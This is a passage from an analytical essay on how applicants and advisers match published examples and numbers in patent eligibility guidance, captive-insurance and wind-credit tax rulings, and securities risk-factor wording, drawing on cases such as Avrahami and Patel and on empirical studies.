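The Supreme Court denied Rideshare's petition in May 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Turns Away Rideshare Company's Bid to Revive Patents*, 2026). In November it denied two more petitions about patent eligibility (Brachmann, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis*, 2026). These denials let the patent office and the Federal Circuit keep using different tests, though they do not mean the Court endorses the decisions below.

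### How much examiners respond to guidance

Matching an example helps only if examiners heed the office's guidance, and they do. In *Adjusting to Alice* (2020), Toole and Pairolero, both economists at the office, studied examiners' first decisions on applications. They compared 33 technology classes in which courts had considered whether a patent claimed an abstract idea with 382 in which courts had considered no eligibility question.

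After the *Alice* decision in 2014, the share of first decisions that rejected an application as ineligible rose from 21.1% to 28.3% in the affected classes, and from 5.4% to 6.2% in the others. In 2019 the patent office told examiners to ask about practical application. The likelihood of such a rejection then fell by 25% in the affected classes relative to the others. Variation between examiners, which the economists used to measure uncertainty, fell by 44% within a year. The Supreme Court had not changed its test since *Alice*.

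The economists worried that applicants would respond to the guidance by rewriting their applications, so they included only applications filed before it came out. This makes the result good evidence that examiners changed their behavior, but it also excludes most of the drafting that would show whether applicants match the examples. The study also doesn't separate the effect of the examples from that of the rest of the guidance.

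Toole and Pairolero also scored the language of each application for abstractness. They found that *Alice* raised the risk of rejection by an extra 1.7 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in abstractness. The inventions described in more abstract language may really have been more abstract, or examiners may have reacted to the words. An applicant who suspects that examiners react to words has a reason to choose concrete ones, whatever the invention.

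A direct test of matching would measure whether claims filed after an example was published use more of its language than earlier claims did. It would need a comparison group from a technology without a new example, because claims about the same technology share vocabulary anyway. It would also need to separate wording that applicants chose from wording that examiners asked for. The case law and professional advice are less systematic evidence. They show that applicants rely on the examples and that lawyers study them, but not how many claims would have read differently if the office had published none.

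### Writing for two reviewers

A lawyer who knows that the office and the courts disagree has to decide which of them to write for. Let a be the chance that the office allows a claim, c the chance that someone later challenges it in court, and f the chance that the court then strikes it down. The chance that the applicant gets a claim and keeps it is

a(1 − cf)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a claim modeled on one of the patent office's examples has an 80% chance of being allowed and, if challenged, a 90% chance of failing in court. A claim written to satisfy the courts has a 50% chance of being allowed and, if challenged, a 10% chance of failing. If 5% of patents are challenged, the claim modeled on the example has about a 76% chance of being allowed and not later failing in court, compared with about 50% for the other claim. With these numbers, the claim modeled on the example is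 more likely to succeed unless the chance of a challenge exceeds about 45%.

The calculation makes the example look somewhat better than it is, because competitors are more likely to challenge a valuable patent. A lawyer can partly avoid the choice by putting both kinds of claim in one application, since examiners and courts can judge each claim separately. Even a claim that would fail in court has some value until a court rejects it. Courts presume that a granted patent is valid, so a competitor has to pay for a lawsuit to get rid of it, and some competitors will buy a license instead.

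Applicants can reasonably deny that they are gaming the system. The office tells its examiners to use the guidance, so an applicant who ignores it risks a rejection that the office's examples would have helped to avoid. When Rideshare's substitute claims were challenged, the head of the office defended them in court. It seems unfair to accuse applicants of evasion for following published instructions that the government itself defends. On this view, the institutions are at fault for leaving two incompatible tests in place.

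The courts' own test is also less settled than the Federal Circuit's confidence in it suggests. Rideshare Displays cited a 2024 study by Matthew Sipe, who coded all of the Federal Circuit's eligibility decisions up to 2023, claim by claim. Sipe found that which judges heard a case was especially strongly associated with whether a claim survived. An applicant who ignored the examples and wrote only for the court would not know in advance which judges would hear the case.

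This reply mostly works as a defense of applicants' honesty. It works less well as a defense of each claim, because the office warns applicants that its examples do not settle other cases, and because some applicants will add a step only to resemble an approved claim. The office and the courts apply different tests, which explains why such a claim can win approval and later fail in court, but not why the applicant added the step. If the courts adopted the office's test, the card company's lawyer would have even more reason to write that the computer blocks the card, since the resulting patent would be harder to overturn.

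## Tax: arrangements built to match the numbers in a ruling

A patent lawyer who wants a claim to resemble an approved one has to judge which words matter. Tax advisers sometimes have an easier job, because many published tax examples contain numbers. If a court approves an insurance company that gets 30% of its business from outsiders, an adviser can set up the next company to get 30% too, even if the court never meant that figure as a threshold.

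Arrangements built to match the numbers in a ruling can turn out very badly, as with small insurance companies that cover their owners' other businesses. Investors in American wind farms also match a published number, but their results are much closer to what the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) intended.

### How a small captive insurer saves tax

A captive insurer covers the risks of businesses related to it by ownership. Many captives are ordinary companies. For example, a chain with thousands of stores may find it cheaper to run its own insurer than to pay a commercial one.

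A business can deduct an insurance premium from its taxable income, but it cannot deduct money it sets aside for its own future losses. An insurer normally pays tax on the premiums it receives, so a group gains little by paying premiums to a captive, an insurer it owns. But section 831(b) of the tax code lets small insurers elect to pay tax only on their investment income. In 2009 and 2010, an insurer qualified if its premiums were no more than $1.2 million a year. Congress later raised the limit to $2.2 million.

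An owner of both the businesses and the captive insurer could therefore deduct $1.2 million a year without anyone paying tax on that money when the captive received it. At a tax rate of 35%, this saves $420,000 a year. If the captive pays few claims, its surplus grows and it can lend the money back to the owner. In *Avrahami v. Commissioner*, Judge Holmes (2017) described this use of a small captive as arguably "only moving money from one pocket to another". Congress created section 831(b) in 1986 to simplify the taxation of small insurers.

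The tax saving depends on whether the payments are really for insurance, which the tax code does not define. The Supreme Court held in 1941 that insurance involves shifting risk and distributing it. A business shifts risk if the insurer bears the loss. An insurer distributes risk if it pools enough independent risks to make its claims fairly predictable, so that each policyholder's losses are paid mostly from other policyholders' premiums. Courts also ask whether the risk can be insured and whether the arrangement looks like insurance as people commonly understand it.

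A simple model shows why it is hard to say how many risks are enough. Suppose that each of n businesses has a probability p of suffering one loss of a fixed size in a year, and that the losses are independent. The standard deviation of total claims, as a fraction of expected claims, is

√((1 − p) / (np))

If p is 10%, this fraction is 150% for four businesses, 87% for 12, 51% for 35 and 10% for 900. Each business that joins makes claims more predictable, but there is no threshold at 12 or any other number. Adding businesses helps much less if one storm could damage them all at once. Anyone who wants a cutoff has to find it outside statistics, and published rulings and cases are the obvious source.

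### The numbers in the 2002 rulings

The IRS (2002) published three revenue rulings on captive insurers in the same issue of its weekly bulletin. Rulings 2002-89 and 2002-90 concern a captive with a single parent company, while Ruling 2002-91 concerns one that insures a group of unrelated businesses. A revenue ruling is a worked example that gives a set of facts and the IRS's conclusion about them. It lacks the force of a regulation, but taxpayers can cite it as precedent.

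| Ruling | Whom the captive insures | Source of its business | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002-89, situation 1 | Its parent company and unrelated customers | 90% of premiums and risk from the parent | Not insurance |
| 2002-89, situation 2 | Its parent company and unrelated customers | Less than 50% of premiums and risk from the parent | Insurance |
| 2002-90 | 12 subsidiaries of the same parent, and nobody else | 5% to 15% of the risk from each subsidiary | Insurance |

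The IRS did not rule on a captive that gets between 50% and 90% of its business from its parent, and it did not describe 12 subsidiaries as a minimum. Both rulings also include many non-numerical facts. The captive charges premiums according to customary industry formulas, state regulators supervise it, the parent does not guarantee its obligations, and it lends nothing to the parent. In Ruling 2002-90, the parent also has a valid non-tax reason for creating the captive, and the 12 subsidiaries together have "a significant volume of independent, homogeneous risks".

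The bulletin warns readers not to apply a ruling to another case unless the facts are "substantially the same". Under what it called a case-by-case approach, the IRS also began to consider requests for rulings on individual captives, so an owner who was unsure could ask for one.

Advisers nevertheless treated the 12 subsidiaries as a minimum. Two expert witnesses for the taxpayers in *Avrahami* cited Ruling 2002-90 and wrote that "there must be at least 12 affiliated corporate policyholders". The IRS had decided only that 12 were enough on certain facts.

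### Avrahami and the 30% share

Benyamin and Orna Avrahami owned three jewelry stores and several commercial properties in Arizona. In 2007 a New York lawyer, Celia Clark, helped them set up a captive called Feedback on the Caribbean island of St. Kitts, with Mrs. Avrahami as its only shareholder. Their businesses had spent a little over $150,000 on insurance in 2006. They deducted over $1.1 million for insurance in 2009 and over $1.3 million in 2010, although they kept all their commercial policies, which cost less than $90,000 a year.

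Clark told Allen Rosenbach, the actuary who priced Feedback's policies, that the Avrahamis had a "target premium" of $1.2 million, the most that section 831(b) allowed. Of this, $840,000 was for policies that Feedback sold directly to the family's businesses. When Rosenbach proposed $899,000 for 2011, Clark steered him back toward $840,000, and Rosenbach reached $835,000 after lowering the policy limits. Rosenbach testified that Clark's emails about this were representative of the comments he received.

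The other $360,000 came from a second number, 30%. Feedback insured only three of the Avrahamis' businesses in 2009 and four in 2010. The couple's own experts accepted that these were too few to spread risk and that Feedback "needed to find an alternative solution". Clark had already told clients that, according to case law, a captive spreads a significant portion of its risk if 30% of its premiums come from unrelated businesses.

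The 30% figure came from *Harper Group v. Commissioner* (1991), not from the 2002 rulings. In that case, the Tax Court accepted a shipping group's captive that earned roughly that share from outsiders. In the arrangement that the IRS approved in Ruling 2002-89, unrelated customers supplied more than half of the premiums. Clark's program applied the 30% to the $1.2 million target, which gave $360,000.

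Clark's clients supplied each other with the outside business through a company called Pan American, which sold only terrorism insurance. In 2009 the Avrahamis' money moved as follows:

1. American Findings, the company that ran the jewelry stores, paid Pan American $360,000 in December for up to $5,525,000 of terrorism coverage.
2. Pan American sold similar policies to 102 other businesses and passed all of the risk to 85 captives that Clark's clients owned.
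3. Feedback agreed to bear 1.797% of the pool's losses. In return, Pan American paid it $360,000 plus interest during 2010, half of it in March, 47.5% in June and the rest in December.

The Avrahamis repeated the exchange the next year. Pan American raised its price from 6.5% to 7% of the policy limit, but American Findings again paid $360,000, so its coverage fell to $5,125,000. The company seems to have set the premium first and let that determine the coverage. A jeweler who wanted protection would more likely have started from what a terrorist attack could cost. The purchase is a good example of writing to the template, because American Findings would apparently have spent $360,000 whatever the risk of terrorism to its stores.

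Feedback had a surplus of more than $3.8 million by the end of 2010, and $1.7 million of it had reached the Avrahamis' personal bank account. Nobody filed a claim against Feedback until March 2013, two months after the IRS sent the couple audit documents in which it noted that there had been no claims.

In court, the Avrahamis argued that Feedback qualified under a rule established in *Harper Group* because unrelated businesses supplied about 33% of its premiums in 2009 and 31% in 2010. Holmes declined to read the case that narrowly, since the captive in *Harper Group* had more than 7,500 unrelated customers and sold them real insurance. He therefore had to decide whether Pan American also sold real insurance before those percentages could count.

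Holmes found that it did not. Pan American charged American Findings about 80 times the rate that its commercial insurer charged for terrorism coverage. The pool covered chemical and biological attacks, which the commercial policy excluded. But it covered no attack in a city of more than 1.5 million people, and it paid only for losses that other insurance left uncovered. Rosenbach knew of no past event that would have triggered a payment. By July 2010 Pan American had about $500,000 of premiums left to pay claims on policies that promised up to $308 million in total.

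The Avrahamis also argued that Feedback spread enough risk just by selling several kinds of policy to their own businesses. The IRS's expert thought that a captive would probably need at least 35 related companies, while the couple's experts mentioned 12. Holmes did not choose between these numbers, because Feedback fell short of both. He considered the number of independent risks even more important than the number of companies. The Tax Court had accepted a captive that covered more than 14,000 employees, 7,100 vehicles and 2,600 stores for the rental chain Rent-A-Center. Feedback covered three stores, about 35 employees and three properties around Phoenix. Holmes named no minimum that the next adviser could design a captive to meet, but this also left the owner of an honest small captive without a number to rely on.

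Holmes also concluded that Feedback did not sell insurance as people commonly understand it. Holmes counted in Feedback's favor that it had met St. Kitts's minimum capital requirement and paid the claims it accepted. But these facts did not outweigh its unreasonable premiums, its contradictory policies and the long-term loans to related parties that made up more than 65% of its assets. The Avrahamis lost their deductions for the premiums.

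But the couple paid no penalty on those deductions. Holmes ruled that they could not reasonably rely on Clark, who had designed and sold the arrangement, but could rely on their local lawyer, Neil Hiller, who had approved the idea. Holmes accepted that they had acted in good faith because no court had yet decided a case about small captives of this kind. He upheld penalties only on some smaller sums that they had taken out of Feedback and failed to report as income.

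### A higher limit and a higher target

Later cases show the same attention to numbers. *Patel v. Commissioner* (Jones 2025) describes two captives belonging to Sunil Patel, an eye surgeon in Texas. Rosenbach priced their policies too. In 2012 Patel's assistant asked the advisers "what the max is that we can pay into the captive". Between 2013 and 2016 Patel's businesses paid the captives a total of just over $4.5 million, while their commercial insurance cost between about $68,000 and $106,000 a year.

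After Congress raised the limit in section 831(b), Patel's advisers expected him to put about $1 million into his new captive and $1.1 million into the old one "to meet the 2017 2.1-2.2 million increase". They did not suggest that his businesses had become riskier. If he had been buying insurance for its own sake, a change in how insurers are taxed should have had much less effect on how much he bought.

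Patel's captives also joined a pool, whose members paid in 51% of their premiums and received much of the money back within a year. A captive that exchanges 51% of its business for other people's risks keeps 49% of its own, just within the "less than 50%" that the IRS had approved in Ruling 2002-89. The ruling could explain the choice of 51%, but the match alone does not prove it.

The Tax Court ruled in 2024 that Patel's captives did not distribute risk and were not selling insurance. The tax years in dispute ended before Holmes decided *Avrahami*, so the case cannot show whether advisers changed their methods afterwards. In 2016 the IRS also declared these arrangements "transactions of interest", which means participants must report them.

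### The wind farm that matches on purpose

Wind-farm owners earn a federal tax credit for each unit of electricity they sell in a farm's first ten years. A credit is useful only to someone who owes tax, and a developer that has just spent heavily on turbines may owe very little. Crowell & Moring's *Victory For The Alternative Energy Industry* explains that developers therefore have to bring in financial investors for the credit to work as Congress intended.

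Developers usually share tax credits with investors through a "partnership flip". The investor contributes money and receives nearly all the credits until it has earned an agreed return. Its share then drops, and the developer takes most of what remains.

The IRS's concern was that an investor might be a partner in name only, paying for credits without taking any of the risks of owning a wind farm. According to Martin (2007), in *Partnership Flip*, investors were receiving 90%, 95%, 99% or even 100% of the economic returns, apart possibly from cash, before the flip. Later that year, the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2007-65* (2007) created a safe harbor. The IRS promised to respect the way a partnership divided its credits if the partnership met every condition, including these:

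- The developer must keep at least 1% of each material item of income and credit, which leaves at most 99% for the investor.
- The investor's later share of income must be at least 5% of its largest share. An investor that starts with 99% must keep at least 4.95%.
- The investor must put in at least 20% of its expected total contribution by the time the farm starts operating or the investor joins, whichever is later, and nobody connected with the project may protect it against losing that money.
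- Nobody may guarantee the credits to the investor, and the developer may not guarantee how much wind there will be.
- The developer may not lend the investor the money for its share.

The IRS added two examples. In the first, the investor receives 99% of the income and credits before the flip and 5% afterwards, and the partnership is valid. In the second, the investor starts with 99.5%, and the partnership would be "closely scrutinized" by the IRS.

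Investors seem to have settled on the highest share allowed. The law firm Hunton and a question-and-answer column on JD Supra both describe 99% as typical. These are practitioners' impressions rather than counts of deals, but investors have an obvious incentive to take the maximum.

Wind investors and captive owners both design their arrangements to match a published number, and both want to pay less tax. The IRS accepts that motive for wind, since the investor in its example joins "primarily to benefit from" the credits. Neither the matching nor the motive explains why one arrangement works as intended and the other does not.

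The main difference is that a wind partnership gets no credit unless its turbines produce electricity and an unrelated party buys it, while a business that pays its captive insurer takes the deduction whether or not the captive ever covers a loss. If the wind fails, the investor gets fewer credits, and the developer cannot make up the difference with a guarantee. The captive's owner, however, ends up with more money if the captive pays no claims.

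The wind investor and the developer also bargain with each other, and an investor that accepts bad terms loses money to the developer. The Avrahamis and Patel were on both sides of their insurance contracts, so they could hope to get back whatever they overpaid in premiums.

The source of the number also matters. The IRS chose 99% as a limit and combined it with conditions that kept some of the investor's money at risk. The judge in *Harper Group* mentioned roughly 30% while describing a large shipping insurer. Clark's clients copied that percentage without the thousands of customers and realistic premiums that had made it persuasive.

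Even a well-designed safe harbor can put pressure on people outside it. The IRS originally warned that it would closely scrutinize partnerships that missed any condition, which Crowell & Moring called "a very anti-taxpayer stance". *Announcement 2009-69* (2009) withdrew the warning and stated that the conditions were neither substantive rules nor audit guidelines. An investor with 99.5% would now have to defend its partnership under ordinary law. This is fairer, because the extra half a percentage point is weak evidence of whether the investor is a real partner.

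People who are not eligible for a safe harbor may copy it anyway. An article on Mondaq reports that investors in historic buildings were using some of the wind principles while they waited for their own guidance. McDermott's *IRS Confirms that Flip Partnership Guidelines Do Not Apply to Solar Projects* describes an IRS memorandum confirming that the wind guidelines do not cover partnerships that claim a different credit, the investment tax credit. These partnerships can use the guidelines as a worked example at most.

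### Economic substance as an override

A court can look beyond the numbers if it suspects that a transaction matches a ruling only in form. In American tax law, the economic substance doctrine lets a court deny tax benefits to a transaction that follows the tax code's words but achieves nothing else of importance. Courts trace the doctrine to *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), in which a taxpayer moved stock through a new corporation solely to avoid tax. The Supreme Court agreed that people may reduce their taxes by lawful means, but it disregarded the transaction as "an elaborate and devious form of conveyance masquerading as a corporate reorganization".

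Courts later disagreed about the test. Some required both a real economic effect and a business purpose, while others accepted either one. In 2010 Congress wrote the doctrine into section 7701(o) of the tax code and required both. Where the doctrine is "relevant", a transaction has economic substance only if

- it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from federal income tax, and
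- the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, apart from federal income tax.

Congress also added a penalty of 20% of the resulting underpayment, or 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the relevant facts. *Tax Court Addresses Economic Substance and Disclosure Penalties in Micro-Captive Case* (2025) reports that practitioners call it a strict liability penalty because it applies regardless of the taxpayer's intent. A sincere belief in a lawyer's advice spared the Avrahamis most of their penalties, but it is not a defense to this one.

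Jones applied the doctrine to Patel's captives in November 2025. The money had moved in a circle and the premiums were excessive, so the arrangement had not meaningfully changed Patel's economic position. Patel had also chosen premiums to maximize deductions and kept commercial policies that covered many of the same risks, so Jones found no substantial purpose besides saving tax. The court had already denied the deductions in 2024 because the arrangement was not insurance, so the doctrine added only the penalty, which was 40% for two of the years. In May 2026 the Tax Court imposed the 40% penalty on another captive's owner in *Kadau v. Commissioner*, according to Federal Tax Procedure's *More on the Economic Substance Doctrine (ESD) and Relevancy in § 7701(o)* (2026).

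Patel argued that the doctrine should not apply, because Congress had deliberately offered small insurers a tax benefit. This argument would suit a wind partnership, which does what Congress wanted to encourage. Jones replied that section 831(b) concerns the tax an insurer pays. Patel could not show that Congress had invited anyone to deduct premiums for something that was not insurance.

The penalty may still be too small to deter anyone who thinks only about money. Let T be the tax that a scheme saves if it survives, q the chance that the IRS detects it and wins, and r the penalty rate. A taxpayer who loses pays T, which was due anyway, plus a penalty of rT. Leaving aside fees and interest, the scheme is worth trying if

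(1 − q)T > qrT, or q < 1/(1 + r)

Without a penalty, a scheme is worth trying whenever it has any chance of success. A 20% penalty deters the taxpayer only if q, the chance that the scheme fails, is above 83%, and a 40% penalty only if q is above 71%. Fees and interest lower these thresholds, but an override still does little on its own if the IRS rarely finds the transactions it is meant to catch.

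### What the override does to certainty

Few courts have had to decide when the 2010 version of the doctrine applies. Jones called *Patel* the Tax Court's first opportunity to do so, 15 years after Congress passed the law. Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *Relevant?* describes an April 2026 ruling in *Liberty Global v. United States* as the first by an appeals court on the meaning of "relevant". This suggests that the IRS rarely took the question to court, but it is a poor guide to how often auditors raised the doctrine, how many taxpayers settled, or how many were deterred from trying a scheme. This may change. In Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global Seen Boosting IRS on Economic Substance Doctrine* (2026), a lawyer for a taxpayers' group said the IRS would probably use the doctrine more aggressively.

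The law firm Davis Polk explains that Liberty Global, a telecommunications company, rearranged its subsidiaries to use a gap between the effective dates of two provisions in the 2017 tax law. The company claimed a $2.4 billion deduction, which the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, denied. According to the law firm Proskauer, the judges held that the economic substance doctrine is relevant at least when a taxpayer tries to "mechanically utilize" the tax code for a benefit that Congress did not intend.

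Business groups asked the court to reconsider. Crowell & Moring's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* summarizes their complaint that the ruling gives the IRS "a blank check" to challenge routine transactions that comply with the tax code. The court refused in August 2026, with three judges dissenting. Judge Eid, writing for the three in the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026), argued that taxpayers need clarity and that the ruling relied too much on courts and the government to provide it.

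The objection has little force for the captives. Nobody in authority had told the Avrahamis that 30% was enough, so the override would have taken away only the certainty their own lawyer had given them. A wind partnership that meets every condition is in a much stronger position, because the IRS has promised in advance to respect how the partnership divides its credits. Liberty Global's case is harder, since the company relied on the text of the statute. If relying on the text is not safe, a company has to predict what a court will later decide Congress intended.

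The Tax Court offers more protection. In *Patel*, Jones first asked whether courts had applied the doctrine to similar transactions before 2010, and found a close match in a 1995 case about an insurance captive in Bermuda. Miller & Chevalier's *Tax Court Decision in Patel Clarifies Scope of the Economic Substance Doctrine* argues that this step greatly reduces the risk to routine transactions. The same step could also favor the inventor of a new scheme, which has few precedents, although Jones noted that courts can still find the doctrine relevant in new settings. The Tenth Circuit's approach deals with new schemes more easily, but makes it harder for an honest company planning an unusual transaction to know whether the doctrine will apply.

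## Securities: standard wording that courts and regulators accept

Companies that sell shares to the US public mostly copy each other's wording, whereas patent applicants and tax advisers copy examples that an authority has published or cases it has decided. When a judge accepts one company's warning to investors, lawyers at other companies can read it in a public filing and reuse it, so the warning works much like a worked example even though nobody wrote it as one.

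These warnings appear in company filings as "risk factors", which describe what makes the shares risky, such as dependence on a single supplier. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) formally required them for share offerings in 1982 and extended the requirement to annual and quarterly reports in 2005, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

Risk factors also protect the company that writes them. Suppose a retailer forecasts 10% growth, achieves 2% and sees its share price fall. Shareholders may sue, claiming that the forecast misled them. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements, which protects the retailer if the forecast came with "meaningful" cautionary statements about important factors that could change the result. A judge who finds the warning adequate typically dismisses the claim early, without asking what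 the executives believed. Without an adequate warning, the retailer may still escape liability if its executives did not know the forecast was false, but it may first have to hand over internal documents.

A company can therefore win a dismissal on its wording alone, which gives it a reason to follow the template. Congress and the SEC both tried to prevent this. The congressional report on the act warned that boilerplate would not be enough, and the SEC tells companies to keep risk factors concise and specific to their own business. *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability*, by the law firm Katten, calls it "well settled" that warnings that would fit any company are not enough. But Congress never defined what makes a warning "meaningful", so judges decide case by case.

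### Which warnings judges and SEC staff reject

In *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021) tested whether judges and SEC staff follow the official guidance. They found that both groups were less likely to fault longer and more generic risk factors. The figures below come from the paper's 2018 working version.

The first sample contained 144 lawsuits in which a judge ruled explicitly on a company's warnings. The researchers matched each ruling to the annual reports the company filed in the period covered by the suit, for a total of fewer than 250 reports. The second sample contained more than 33,000 annual reports. SEC staff had sent comment letters about the risk factors in about 1,600 of these, which they do when they find a deficiency in a filing they review.

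The researchers measured three features of each risk factor section:

- Length is the number of words, compared with the section written by the company's closest peer. The closest peer is the company in the same industry with the most similar description of its business.
- Lack of specificity is how few names, dates, amounts and similar references the section contains for its length, again compared with the closest peer.
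- Standardization is the share of words in sentences that rely on three-word phrases common in the industry. A phrase counts as common if between 10% and 90% of the industry's risk factor sections use it. On average, standardized sentences made up 55% of a section.

The table compares a company a quarter of the way up the range for each feature with one three-quarters of the way up.

| Higher value of | Chance that a judge finds the warnings inadequate | Chance of an SEC letter about risk factors |
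|---|---|---|
| Length | 7.6 percentage points lower | No clear difference |
| Lack of specificity | 13.7 percentage points lower | No clear difference |
| Standardization | No clear difference | 0.5 percentage points lower |

The difference in length is large, running from a section about 31% shorter than the closest peer's to one about 63% longer. The SEC result is small in absolute terms, at one fewer letter for every 200 reports, but only about 5% of the reports drew a letter, so this amounts to about a tenth fewer letters.

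The direction of the two results for judges is more certain than their size. The sizes come from a statistical model that controlled for 20 risk topics as well as industry, year and region, which is many controls for fewer than 250 reports. Several reports could also share one ruling. The researchers left the topic controls out of their main analysis because they worried about overfitting, which means fitting a model to the quirks of a small sample. Length and lack of specificity still mattered without those controls.

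Judges' stated reasons help explain the pattern. The researchers read 409 rulings from lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2015. In the 145 rulings against the company's warnings, the most common reason was that the company had left out a material risk, which judges gave in 51 rulings. They cited vague wording in 35. In the 264 rulings for the company, judges cited the length of the warnings in 30 and their similarity to wording that earlier courts had accepted in 13. One judge approved the warnings of a company called Fusion-io because they were "virtually identical to language approved by the Ninth Circuit", a federal appeals court. The Cleveland Clinic had also argued from resemblance and lost, but it was relying on the patent office's approval, which the court did not have to follow.

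The SEC's letters also give companies more reason to add text than to remove it. In a random sample of 200 letters, staff asked companies to add a risk factor in 57 letters and to remove a risk factor in only seven. They asked for more specific information in 84, so they seem to want the specificity that the guidance recommends. But a company is less likely to get a letter if its text resembles its peers'.

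A director at a Big Four accounting firm told the researchers that the firm keeps a database of risk factors and SEC comment letters, and uses the letters to estimate how likely a client's disclosure is to receive one.

### Common wording or common risks

These correlations do not prove that generic wording causes approval. All banks lose money when borrowers default, and they would describe that risk in similar terms even if none had read another bank's filing. A company with ordinary risks may use generic wording without omitting much, and SEC staff would have less to ask about whatever wording it used.

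The researchers tried to rule this out by comparing companies that discussed the same topics, using 200 topics for the SEC sample. Standardized text still drew fewer letters. The result also held among companies that had received some SEC letter that year, and whose filings SEC staff must therefore have reviewed. But topics are broad, so two drug companies may both discuss clinical trials when only one has a trial in trouble. The researchers accept that the link may not be causal and that the more generic sections may have been better in ways the study did not measure.

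They also measured phrases common across the whole market rather than within one industry, and found no link with SEC letters. They suggest that SEC staff, who specialize by industry, learn to treat the industry's usual wording as adequate. That is plausible, but companies in the same industry also share more risks, which could explain the finding about as well.

Length itself could help a disclosure succeed in court without any judge being fooled. A retailer that warns of port closures, strikes and fraud has told investors more than one that warns only of port closures. Since firms most often lose because they left something out, the longer list should do better.

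Specificity scores are harder to interpret because the software counts names and numbers. A section could explain in detail how one supplier's failure would stop production and still score low if it contained few names or numbers. Judges who praise a warning for being specific may mean that kind of explanation.

The published article has more direct evidence of copying. After a judge finds a company's risk factors adequate, other companies in the industry borrow that wording more often. Judges' rulings also lead companies to lengthen their own risk factor sections. The borrowed warnings may still be true of the companies that use them.

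### Writing about a new risk

Covid-19 made the spread of wording easier to observe, because no company had a paragraph about it at the end of 2019. By January 31, 2020, only 0.7% of companies had mentioned the virus in their SEC filings, according to *The Spread of Covid-19 Disclosure* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020). The share reached 22% by the end of February, 64% by the end of March and 86% by the end of April.

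*Covid-19 Risk Factors and Boilerplate Disclosure*, by the law professors Stephen Choi, Mitu Gulati, Xuan Liu and Adam Pritchard, covers the annual and quarterly reports of 3,000 companies from January 2020 to the end of 2023. A passage quoted in Allen Matkins' *Boilerplate Risk Factors* describes "follow the leader" copying of the earliest disclosures, which produced considerable boilerplate. Companies were then slow to update the text even when the facts had changed.

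The slow updating is stronger evidence that companies wrote to the template than the similarity of their paragraphs. Honest companies facing the same virus might have independently written similar paragraphs in April 2020. But if they were simply describing a shared risk, they should all have revised those paragraphs as vaccines arrived and offices reopened.

Morrison (2020), in *COVID-19*, reports that a law firm reviewed 75 companies and found that about 63% had updated their Covid-19 risk factor between the first and second quarters of 2020. This is compatible with the professors' finding, because the law firm looked at a few months when conditions were changing very fast, while the professors followed many more companies for four years. Some companies may also have kept an outdated warning as a precaution, since deleting it would have looked foolish if another wave had come.

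Choi and colleagues conclude that their findings are consistent with companies worrying about the drawbacks of disclosure and writing company-specific disclosures only when doing so benefits them beyond satisfying the SEC. For example, a company that explained how a lockdown would affect its factories would also have given that information to its competitors.

### What boilerplate costs a company going public

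Generic text seems expensive when a company first sells shares to the public. McClane (2019), in *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking*, used text-comparison software to study 2,751 of these initial public offerings between 1996 and 2015. Investors usually know little about such a company beyond its prospectus, the document that describes the company and the shares. The company's lawyers usually adapt text from recent offerings by similar companies, revising it as they learn more about their client.

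McClane found that 10% more boilerplate in a prospectus was associated with about $65,000 less in legal fees. But it was also associated with as much as $5 million to $6 million in lost proceeds, because the company sold its shares for less than they traded for later that day. Investors may demand this discount when they know less about a company. More boilerplate in some parts of the prospectus was also associated with a 1.5% to 4% higher probability of a securities fraud lawsuit over the offering.

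Half of the risk factors in the online furniture retailer Wayfair's prospectus contained language copied from other companies' recent offerings, compared with an average of 32%. Wayfair warned of competition from "furniture stores, big box retailers, department stores" and other broad groups, but did not name Overstock.com, a close rival with a similar business model. When an analyst firm pointed out the omission months later, Wayfair's shares fell by more than 11% in a day.

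Investors sued Wayfair, and a court dismissed the case in 2016. The court thus accepted the generic warning even though it served investors badly. Using it doesn't seem to have saved Wayfair money on lawyers, since its legal fees were about average for similar offerings by the same law firm.

McClane mostly studied different questions from Cazier and colleagues. McClane measured how often companies were sued, while Cazier and colleagues looked only at companies that had already been sued. Their findings on lawsuits may both hold, since generic text could attract more lawsuits and also help to defeat them. The legal setting also differs, because the 1995 safe harbor does not cover forecasts made in an initial public offering, although an older judge-made doctrine gives similar protection. The studies do conflict on the SEC's response. McClane found no significant link between boilerplate and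 the scrutiny a prospectus received.

McClane's figures are also correlations. A company with a confusing business may be hard to describe and hard to price, regardless of how much text its lawyers copy. McClane compared similar offerings to reduce this problem but still cautions that the analysis cannot establish causation.

### Why companies keep using it

Protection from lawsuits may not be worth enough to explain the habit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listed company has a 4% chance of a lawsuit each year and that a ruling against its warnings costs it $20 million. If vaguer text really cuts the chance of that ruling by 13.7 percentage points, it saves the company

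4% × 13.7% × $20 million ≈ $110,000 a year

At that rate, a company that lost $5 million at its public offering would need about 45 years to recover it. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured boilerplate differently, but it suggests that companies have other reasons for using it.

McClane thinks the best explanation for boilerplate is that companies use it instead of producing information. A company can hide something sensitive, or skip some of the work of investigating itself, if it accepts a lower price for its securities, because investors then do more of the research and expect a discount in return. Habit is another possibility, since the lawyer who drafts a better paragraph does the work and every later company can copy it for free.

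The people who draft the prospectus also see the harm from a missing warning more clearly than the harm from wording that lowers the share price. A missing warning can become evidence in a lawsuit that examines the lawyers' work. Nobody can trace a lower share price to a particular sentence, and the company and its existing owners bear the loss. The banks that sell the shares have mixed incentives, because the investors who buy at the lower price are often their regular clients.

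### The SEC's attempt to discourage generic risks

In 2020 the SEC amended its risk factor rule, Item 105 of Regulation S-K, to require companies to disclose "material" risks instead of the "most significant" ones. A company that includes generic risks must now put them at the end of the risk factor section, under the heading "General Risk Factors". If the section is longer than 15 pages, the company must also add a summary of no more than two pages near the front of the report.

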